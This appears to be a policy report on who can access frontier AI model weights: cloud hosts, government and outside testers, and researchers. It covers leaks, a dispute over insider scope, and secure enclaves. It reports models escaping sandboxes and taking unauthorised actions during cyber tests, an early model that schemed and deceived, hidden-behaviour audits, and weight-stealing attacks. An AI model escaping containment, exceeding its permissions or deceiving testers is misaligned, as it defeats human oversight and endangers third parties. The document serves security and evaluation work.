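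Habryka guessed in a postscript that Microsoft's weaker security would expose Claude to many more attackers, though he stressed he was not confident. A US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in 2024, after hackers linked to China read American officials' email. That finding is weak evidence about the security of Claude's weights, which may not have been in Microsoft's data centres.

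### Could the hosts take the weights?

Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these data centres or access logs that the host couldn't alter. A host could also send a request for a new server to a machine other than the one Anthropic expected. A commenter on the post objected that someone standing next to a server can't necessarily read its data, and cited Nitro. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand them.

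The paper describes requirements, so it doesn't show which of Anthropic's hosts fall short. TEE.fail, an attack that researchers described in October 2025, is better evidence for Habryka's general point. It used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from servers with encrypted memory. The fourth premise is therefore plausible, but it remains unproven because nobody has publicly demonstrated a theft from the machines that serve Claude, and a laboratory attack on one server doesn't show that a team could do the same unnoticed in a working data centre.

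Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about 6% that one of them would decide within a year that stealing a competitor's weights was worth the risk. To show how theft could be worth the risk, he imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that theft made this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1), so the theft would be profitable only if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. Habryka used Volkswagen as a comparison, which lost about a third of its market value within days when its emissions fraud became public in 2015. On those figures, the theft would roughly break even for shareholders, and the executives would also risk prison.

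The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that the chance of Microsoft having such a team was close to zero. He may be right, which would make theft unlikely, but Anthropic's policy did not limit its promise to attackers with a strong motive to steal the weights.

### Anthropic's two replies

Clinton wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, and that "cloud environments are no different". Anthropic had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of those companies could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that a policy update of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

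Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, publicly gave the same reason, that the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can require the same controls everywhere without intending them to stop a particular attacker. But a reader who saw only Clinton's first reply could easily have concluded that Claude was protected from the companies hosting it.

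### The May 2025 footnote

The update changed a footnote about insiders. ASL-3 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people a government had recruited or coerced. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as anyone who has, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic called this a minor revision on its policy page. The change took effect eight days before the company activated ASL-3.

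The footnote leaves unclear whether an insider has to work for Anthropic, and whether "access to systems" means permission to use the weights or any ability to reach the machines. For example, a technician who replaces faulty parts may be able to touch a server that holds Claude without having permission to read anything on it.

Karnofsky thought it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which uses a definition that includes contractors and vendors. Habryka answered that he had asked somewhere between 5 and 15 people and none of them read the policy this way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected.

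Karnofsky then said that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not know why the footnote referred to systems. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and expected the insiders at partners to be outnumbered by those at Anthropic. He considered partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights to be within the scope of ASL-3. This changes who is covered:

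| Person at a cloud company | Insiders work only for Anthropic (Habryka) | Insiders have authorised access to weights (Karnofsky) | Insiders have access to the systems (literal wording, applied to partners) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer with permission to handle the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Technician who can only reach the servers | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Executive with no access who orders a theft | Covered | Covered | Excluded if they could request access |
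| Salesperson with no possible access | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The wording of version 2.2 supports Habryka on who counts as an insider. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion on the grounds that few "employees" could steal a model. A separate clause requires Anthropic to document how models in partners' environments will meet the standard. If Anthropic had meant to exclude some of those partners' staff, that clause would have been the obvious place to do it.

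Karnofsky's clarification also undercuts his first reply. Habryka had described an espionage team with physical access but no permission to use the weights, and on Karnofsky's reading ASL-3 should stop such a team. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought this protection unlikely. Their dispute had begun over wording, but the remaining disagreement was factual, and outsiders had no evidence to settle it.

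The exchange also did not establish who at the cloud companies has authorised access. Habryka was surprised that anyone there had it. If the chief executives have it, a theft that one of them ordered might be out of scope after all.

### Whether the 2026 policy settles the dispute

Under version 2.2, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decides what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means. Anthropic then aims to clarify it in the next update. Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major cloud companies, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision.

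The next update, version 3.0, removed the whole ASL-3 standard, including the footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still does not define an insider. Its recommendations for the industry mention "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees. That is closer to Karnofsky's usage, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally, and the phrase can't show what the 2025 footnote meant.

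The same recommendations make an exception at the threshold for automated research, where companies subject to a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all under such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendations without defending its weights against its hosts. No such regime exists yet, so no company qualifies for the exception.

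According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report puts corporate espionage within the scope of the company's current security and sophisticated insiders outside it. It is unclear which category would include a thief employed by a cloud company. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* promises further work on "more sophisticated insider threats" but doesn't say whether these insiders include partners' staff.

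Anthropic could answer most of this without helping an attacker. It could say whether ASL-3 is meant to stop a host's staff who have only physical access, and roughly how many people outside Anthropic have authorised access to weights. Readers would then know whether the promise excludes ten trusted engineers or thousands of people.

### The LLaMA leak

Partners' copies have leaked in at least two confirmed cases, neither of which involved an attack on a data centre. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, deciding on applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

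The four models together have about 117 billion parameters, which take up 235 GB at 16 bits each. Meta used almost 1.8 million processor-hours to train them, which would cost about $3.5 million at $2 an hour. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that could run a 4-bit version on a laptop.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its release strategy. It also sent legal notices to have copies and download tools removed from websites, but it could not recall the files people already had. In June, two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before the release. The following month, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence.

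Vetting each applicant does not help much when many are approved. In a hypothetical case where Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%. A developer can therefore trust nearly every recipient and still expect to lose control of the weights.

### The Miqu leak

The French company Mistral shared its model with far fewer outsiders. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through an API. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

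The leaked files were quantized versions of Mistral's model, the largest at about 5 bits per weight, or roughly 49 GB. Users soon converted that version back to a 16-bit format so they could fine-tune it and merge it with other models. The conversion did not restore the precision lost in quantization, but the result was good enough to build on. A policy that protected only the full-precision original would not have covered the leaked files.

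Mensch also said that the copy was watermarked. He did not explain how, but a developer can make small changes to the weights that differ for each customer and barely affect the model's answers. If a copy appears online, the developer can use these changes to identify which customer received it. The changes have to be large enough to survive quantization, and two customers who compared their copies could find some of the differences. A watermark can identify the source only after a leak, though the prospect of being identified may deter a careful employee.

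Mensch only suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit, and Mistral did not force the files off the internet. Mistral could be relaxed because the model was old, but a developer could not respond this way if its current model could help with weapons.

### Later cases

In July 2024, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B appeared online a day before Meta published them, so the leak made little difference. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in 2026 did not take its weights.

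The customer's employee who leaked Miqu presumably had permission to use the file. On Karnofsky's reading, someone in the same position at one of Anthropic's partners would be a sophisticated insider, whom ASL-3 is not meant to stop. Habryka and Anthropic argued mostly about people who could reach the servers but had no permission to use the weights. The Miqu leak suggests that a developer should worry at least as much about people at its partners who do have permission, and should give a partner a copy only where query access is not enough.

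## Access for government testers and outside evaluators before release

Outside testers, like a developer's own red-teamers, usually need only query access. But developers often give outside testers versions with few or no safeguards, and the US government also runs some models on networks that the developer can't access.

### What testers receive

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other parts of the government could take part. NIST does not say how CAISI connects to the models or whether CAISI has ever held weights.

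The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that both UK AISI and Apollo tested the model. MindStudio, a software vendor, says Apollo had roughly three days for testing.

In the table, a dash means that the published summaries leave the point unclear.

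| Tester | Model | Version | Time | Route and weights | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Many, from several developers | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | — | — | NIST |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Without cyber safeguards | — | — | Anthropic |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 5 | — | — | — | Anthropic |
| METR | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (2025) | — | About three weeks | — | METR |
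| METR | Claude Mythos 5 | — | — | — | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | An early snapshot | — | — | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | — | About three days | — | MindStudio |
| Various evaluators | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | With harmlessness training, without it, or both | — | — | Anthropic |
| Outside cyber testers | Anthropic's pre-release models since August 2026 | With reduced cyber safeguards | — | API, so the weights stay where Anthropic runs the model | Anthropic |

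None of these sources reports that a tester received weights, and the word "access" alone doesn't show that one did. The clearest evidence is in the last row, where Anthropic asks outside cyber testers to allow only one connection out of the testing environment by default, to the model's API. A tester who had the weights would not need that connection.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and stricter access controls that OpenAI introduced for Astra's checkpoints in its own development and internal use. These measures would protect a copy on a tester's machine only if OpenAI extended them to that copy.

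### Government schemes for early access

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Access would come with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order doesn't define "access", so the scheme could involve anything from a login to a copy of the weights.

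The agencies' detailed framework might settle this, but outsiders can't read it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation recommends publishing such criteria and bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities. This would make the decisions more credible, but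 each new assessor would be another organisation with access to an unreleased model, or possibly a copy of it.

CAISI's own reports could have shown which versions it tested, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

UK AISI's access to new models before release has depended on US policy. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an October report in the Telegraph that the Trump administration had dropped its request that developers not share new models with UK AISI before release. Developers can easily comply with such a request when testers only have query access, by not issuing a key for the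 next model, but they could not be sure of recovering weights they had already handed over.

### Five ways to give a tester a model

| Route | Who controls the weights | What happens to the developer's access claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary interface | The developer or its cloud host | Unaffected, since the tester is like any other customer |
| Special interface with safeguards off | The developer or its cloud host | The claim about weights holds, but a claim that safeguards cover every version in use fails |
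| Work on the developer's premises | The developer | Holds if visitors can't read or copy the weights |
| Hardware that the developer supplies | The developer controls the software, and the tester controls the room | Depends on whether "our systems" includes that machine |
| A copy on the tester's own systems | The tester | True only if the developer counts the tester among those with weight access |

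Testers using an ordinary interface see what customers will get, including refusals and filters. For a special interface, the developer issues a key that turns off the classifiers or sends requests to a helpful-only version of the model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but anyone who obtains the key can use the unprotected model until the developer revokes it. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview used an API key. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting each key to one model, the tester's own network and a fixed period.

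Testers who work on the developer's premises can run experiments that need activations or gradients without taking the data away. Their legal and security status is less clear. Anthropic's 2025 standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and if that term extends beyond employees, it might include a visiting tester with access to the machines that process weights.

Supplying hardware is practical even for a very large model. A 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter example takes up 0.5 TB, and a server with eight processors with 141 GB of memory each can hold about 1.1 TB. The developer can encrypt the drive, keep the administrator's password and collect the machine after the tests. But until then the machine is in the tester's building and the tester could open it, which is the kind of physical access that attacks like TEE.fail require.

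If the tester keeps a copy on its own systems, the developer has to rely on the tester's security and on its word that it has deleted the copy. The contract can require deletion and allow inspections, but neither would undo a leak.

### The EU Code's rules for evaluators

Signatories of the *Code of Practice* must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

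The Code says evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. It also says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The three days Apollo reportedly had with Astra would be far too short by that standard, though they may be enough for a narrow test. The American scheme's 30 days include about 21 business days, so a developer that offered the full period would just meet the Code's minimum.

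In return, evaluators need "appropriate internal and external information security protocols" and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. The Code doesn't specify what level of security is appropriate. It sets a minimum strength of attacker that developers' own controls must withstand but no minimum for evaluators, so a small nonprofit could be qualified to test a model and still be easy for attackers to breach.

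The Code partly addresses this by making evaluators' access subject to its rule on background checks. That rule covers employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights. It probably doesn't cover an evaluator who only sends queries, since that person can't read the weights, but it may cover one who works on the machine that holds them.

The Code lists ways to give evaluators access to a model only in its provisions on monitoring after release. Under those provisions, access may be through an API, "on-premise access (including transport)", hardware that the developer provides, or weights that anyone can download. "On-premise" most likely means the developer's premises, since the list mentions supplied hardware separately. The list omits a private copy on the evaluator's own systems, although "may" suggests that other routes are possible.

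If a developer sent an evaluator a private copy before release, the rules on stored weights would still cover that copy. The developer would have to list it in its registry and encrypt it in transit and storage as appropriate, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. It could use other methods that achieve the same objectives, but it would still be responsible for protecting the copy on the evaluator's server.

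The report that developers send the AI Office on each model must describe the access they gave outside evaluators, unless the evaluators supply this information directly. The AI Office may therefore have many of the details marked with dashes in the table of testers. The public versions of these reports need only high-level descriptions.

### The testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment had an unintended internet connection. In August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In all these cases the models ran without cyber safeguards, as the tests required.

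According to the public accounts, the incidents did not involve weights. They still matter for access claims because they show that a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and yet lose control of what the model does elsewhere. The tester's machines, which were open to the internet, ran the model's answers as commands.

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and restarted them with a set of practices that it asks every such tester to adopt:

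- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Keep the API keys outside the sandbox.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because models look for other ways forward when a task is impossible.
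- State in every prompt what the model may and may not do.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about prompts comes from the July incidents. Testers had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet", which is still a clear instruction if the sandbox turns out to be open.

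Clear instructions alone are not enough. Futurum Group reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra still took out-of-scope actions, including simulated supply-chain attacks, in a minority of cases when the limits were explicit. Even rare failures add up because testers run the same evaluation many times. If one run in 10,000 led to an escape, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one.

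Another incident illustrates why the weights should be on a different machine from the test. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. If the partner had been running a local copy of the model, a similar flaw might have let the model read its own weights. If a tester uses an API instead, the most the model could find on the tester's machine is other people's files and perhaps a badly stored key.

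Anthropic's practices mainly concern containing the model. They don't specify how testers should vet their staff, how long they should keep transcripts or how soon they should report a lost key. Transcripts from a version without safeguards could contain dangerous information, and a rival could use them for distillation. Anthropic may set these requirements in its contracts, but readers can't assume it does.

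Real-time monitoring must also comply with the EU Code, which bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This stops a developer from studying the questions and training its next model to pass. Under Anthropic's practices, the tester runs the monitor, which avoids the conflict. A developer that wanted to monitor the tests itself would need permission, which testers could reasonably give for safety alerts but refuse for training.

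### Copies on government networks

Some government copies are for everyday use rather than testing. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Vox reported that OpenAI staff carried the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases in May 2025. The laboratory also moved Venado to a classified network.

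In this case the weights did leave the developer, because a model can run on Venado only if Venado holds its weights. The laboratory has physical custody, and OpenAI presumably can't log in to a classified network from outside. OpenAI would need the laboratory's cooperation to inspect or delete the copy, probably through staff with security clearances. OpenAI said in its announcement that cleared researchers would advise on some nuclear security work, but it did not describe any right to delete the model.

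OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute its weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft. The transfer to Los Alamos also made that statement out of date. Someone who relied on it in late 2025 would have been wrong about at least one copy, even though OpenAI had publicly announced the deployment.

Anthropic also seems to have little control over Claude Gov once it is in Amazon's classified clouds. In a March 2026 court declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that Anthropic could not log in to the military's systems to change or disable Claude and had no remote kill switch. Updates needed approval from the government and the cloud company. Anthropic had been accused of being a potential saboteur of military operations, so it had a reason to stress how little control it had. But if the declaration is accurate, Anthropic can't delete these copies on its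 own.

OpenAI claimed more control when it announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. It said it would deploy its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards and keep cleared staff involved. These commitments suggest that OpenAI can observe or restrict how the models behave, but they don't establish who holds the weights or whether OpenAI could remove them if the Pentagon objected.

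CAISI's tests may involve similar copies, because NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments. A tester can't send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server, so the model has to run somewhere cleared for classified material. That could be a cloud company's classified data centre or a machine that the government owns. The government would hold a copy only in the second case, and NIST doesn't specify which CAISI uses.

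Developers can't publish everything about classified deployments, but they could state whether their access claims cover copies on government networks and whether they can inspect or delete those copies. Neither statement would reveal where a machine is or what the government does with it.

### Whether testing justifies the exposure

Outside testing has been useful in practice. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 it had tested, because the model schemed and deceived too readily, and Anthropic released a later version. Outside testers need versions without refusals for the same reason developers' own teams do. It is harder to say whether they ever need the weights on their own systems.

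Suppose a developer gives six outside organisations either keys or weights, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing what it was given. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 5.9%. The developer can revoke a lost key, which limits the damage to what someone did with it before then, but a loss of weights is permanent. These percentages are invented, but keys are safer than weights whatever the true figures are.

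A tester might want its own copy of the model to ask classified questions, to keep its tests hidden from the developer, or to retrain the model as a thief would. Developers can meet the need for retraining by letting testers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The Code's ban on analysing test runs helps keep the questions private, although a tester has to trust the developer to obey it. Classified questions are the strongest reason for a separate copy, but even they may require only a cloud service cleared for classified work.

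A special interface should therefore be the default, with separate copies only for government tests that can't run any other way. Shortening the testing period would also reduce exposure, since a stolen key stops working when it expires. But going from 20 business days to three would give testers 85% less time. Restricting the key to the tester's own network would remove much of that risk without shortening the tests.

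## Access to model internals for outside safety researchers

Researchers can usually find out what a model does by querying it. To learn why it behaves that way, or whether it has capabilities its answers don't reveal, they often need deep access, meaning any access beyond ordinary queries. Most forms of deep access don't create another copy of the weights.

### Six levels of access

| Access | Research it allows | What it reveals about the weights | New copy of the weights? |
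| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled text | Behavioural tests, hand-written attacks | Almost nothing directly, though it allows distillation | No |
| Output probabilities | Measuring rare behaviour, attacks guided by small changes in probability | The model's width and sometimes its final layer | No |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Searching for hidden capabilities, testing whether safeguards last | Little directly | Yes, on the developer's servers |
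| Activations | Interpretability | Possibly parts of layers, if the researcher exports enough of them | No |
| Gradients | Automated searches for harmful inputs, tracing the causes of an answer | Potentially more than activations | No |
| The weights | All of the above, with any method | Everything | Yes, in the researcher's hands |

Output probabilities help researchers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A researcher who can see the probability of each token in that answer can multiply them to get the answer's probability without sampling.

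Fine-tuning can bring out capabilities that prompts miss. In 2025, Che and colleagues tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge and found that even the best of them could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The researcher never holds the fine-tuned versions, but each is a new set of weights, or at least a new adapter, that the developer has to guard and eventually delete.

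Activations can support conclusions that would be hard to reach with queries alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might pander to its users' political views. An auditor with only query access can collect answers and look for bias. With activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal numbers whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and is unlikely to adapt its answers to them.

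Activations can also expose weights, because each layer computes its outputs by multiplying its inputs by its weights. Casper and colleagues warn that someone could reconstruct the weights from some of these outputs, but they consider sharing a small subset of the weights unlikely to be dangerous. A rule that only bans sharing weights would therefore block some low-risk sharing while allowing the release of activations that could reveal the weights.

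Gradients let a program search systematically for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, because they show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Gradients for the weights contain one number per weight, so a full set for the trillion-parameter example would be as large as the model.

### The final layer of OpenAI's models

RAND's example of weights leaking through an API comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The recovered weights matched the real ones almost exactly, apart from a mathematical transformation that the outputs don't reveal. The attack also showed that the models' widths (how many numbers each layer passes on per token) were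 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width. They estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another, but did not attempt it. OpenAI approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

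A thief could not run a model with only its final layer. If the trillion-parameter model had a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would hold 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that nobody has done so since, and attributes this to how little the outputs reveal about deeper layers rather than to researchers overlooking a method. Methods that recover whole networks, including one from 2019 that uses gradients, work only on much smaller and simpler models.

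Recovering babbage's final layer took up to 40 million queries, because the API returned only a few probabilities at a time. A developer could therefore give approved researchers access to probabilities but limit the number of queries. The limit would have to be much lower if the interface returned the probability of every token.

### How much data saved activations take up

If the trillion-parameter model has 100 layers, each producing the 33 KB of activations per token calculated earlier, saving the activations from every layer takes 3.3 MB per token. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier example, that an intruder can send out one megabyte per second unnoticed.

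| Experiment | Tokens | Layers | Data | Time to export |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read one layer on 50 prompts of 100 tokens | 5,000 | 1 | 0.16 GB | 3 minutes |
| Train a simple classifier | 10,000 | 1 | 0.33 GB | 5 minutes |
| Follow one long conversation through the model | 10,000 | 100 | 33 GB | 9 hours |
| Train a sparse autoencoder for one layer | 1 billion | 1 | 33 TB | 1 year |
| Train sparse autoencoders for every layer | 1 billion | 100 | 3,300 TB | 104 years |

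The totals depend on the model's design. Kimi K2, an open model with about one trillion parameters, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, which reduces the data per token to about 0.9 MB.

A developer could let researchers export the results of the smallest experiments and still block theft of the weights, because those results are far smaller than a 4-bit serving copy, which is 500 GB. Nobody can learn more about the weights than fits in the data they receive, so a 1 GB export limit would let out at most 0.2% of the serving copy.

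This limit is weaker if researchers can run their own code on the weights, because the code could compress them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported compression of up to a hundredfold, which would shrink the full 2 TB to 20 GB, so 1 GB would hold 5% of the weights. The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, since 1 GB of text is more than enough to train a student model.

Even a finished sparse autoencoder can be too large to export. One with a million features for a single layer would take up about 66 GB.

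### The case for deeper access in 2023 and 2024

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) provided the early evidence that researchers had too little access. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models, five used an API, two combined several kinds of access and one used a model built in-house. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone.

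Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on. One said their laboratory had given up entire projects because it lacked access. Eight complained that developers gave out too little information about their models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had never been trained that way.

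Bucknall and Trager found that ordinary sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time. Casper and colleagues argued a few months later that rigorous audits need more than sampling. Testing a finite number of inputs can reveal failures but can't prove that none remain, whereas an auditor who understood the model's internal workings could rule some out. They also noted that researchers had used gradients from open models to design several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

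*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box (query) access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about how the actual system behaves and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This position doesn't rule out deeper access for some audits. In 2024, the case for deeper access rested mainly on what the techniques it allows could do in principle, since hardly anyone had compared auditors with different levels of access to the same model.

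### Results from auditors with more and less access

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, only the teams with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent did this 16 times for each combination of version and tools, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

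| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent, and none of these setups used the internals of the model being studied. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With models that had learned from example conversations, the tools changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

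Activations may still be useful to auditors despite these results. Three of the tools read activations only on 50 generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use these tools to check a particular suspicion. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A stronger agent or human experts, like the teams in the 2025 experiment, might have done better.

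The most useful tools needed more than a normal chat window, because the auditor had to control the format of the prompt. A developer can offer that control through an API without revealing activations or copying the model. This would be an easy first improvement for auditors looking for this kind of hidden behaviour.

### Visiting researchers and remote experiments

Bringing outside researchers to the developer's site is the most flexible way to give them deep access to a model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues compare such visitors to the more than 300 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. A visiting researcher can change the code that runs the model and follow up on surprising results the same day. The developer has to stop visitors from copying files, but it already has to do the same with its own staff. Casper and colleagues think employees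 may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because developers regularly recruit from each other.

However, the developer chooses which visitors to admit and can ask to approve what they publish, so this arrangement suits joint research better than a critical audit.

Outsiders could also submit experiments remotely, through tools like those Anthropic planned in 2024. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which researchers first write and test their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already runs remote experiments on the activations of large open models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Open models have no secret weights to protect, so the developer of a closed model would also have to review the code or restrict what it can return.

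Two of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed in 2023 about whether interpretability could work this way. One thought researchers could examine some structures without seeing the underlying numbers, while the other said the field still needed "full code access".

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It lets a developer and a tester combine secret weights with secret test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

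1. One party starts the enclave on a suitable server. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
2. The processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of software as it loads. It signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the software is open source, anyone can rebuild it and see whether the hashes match.
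4. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Both parties approve the code that will run. Either can hide parts of its own code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the code and releases only the agreed results. When it shuts down, it destroys the temporary key.

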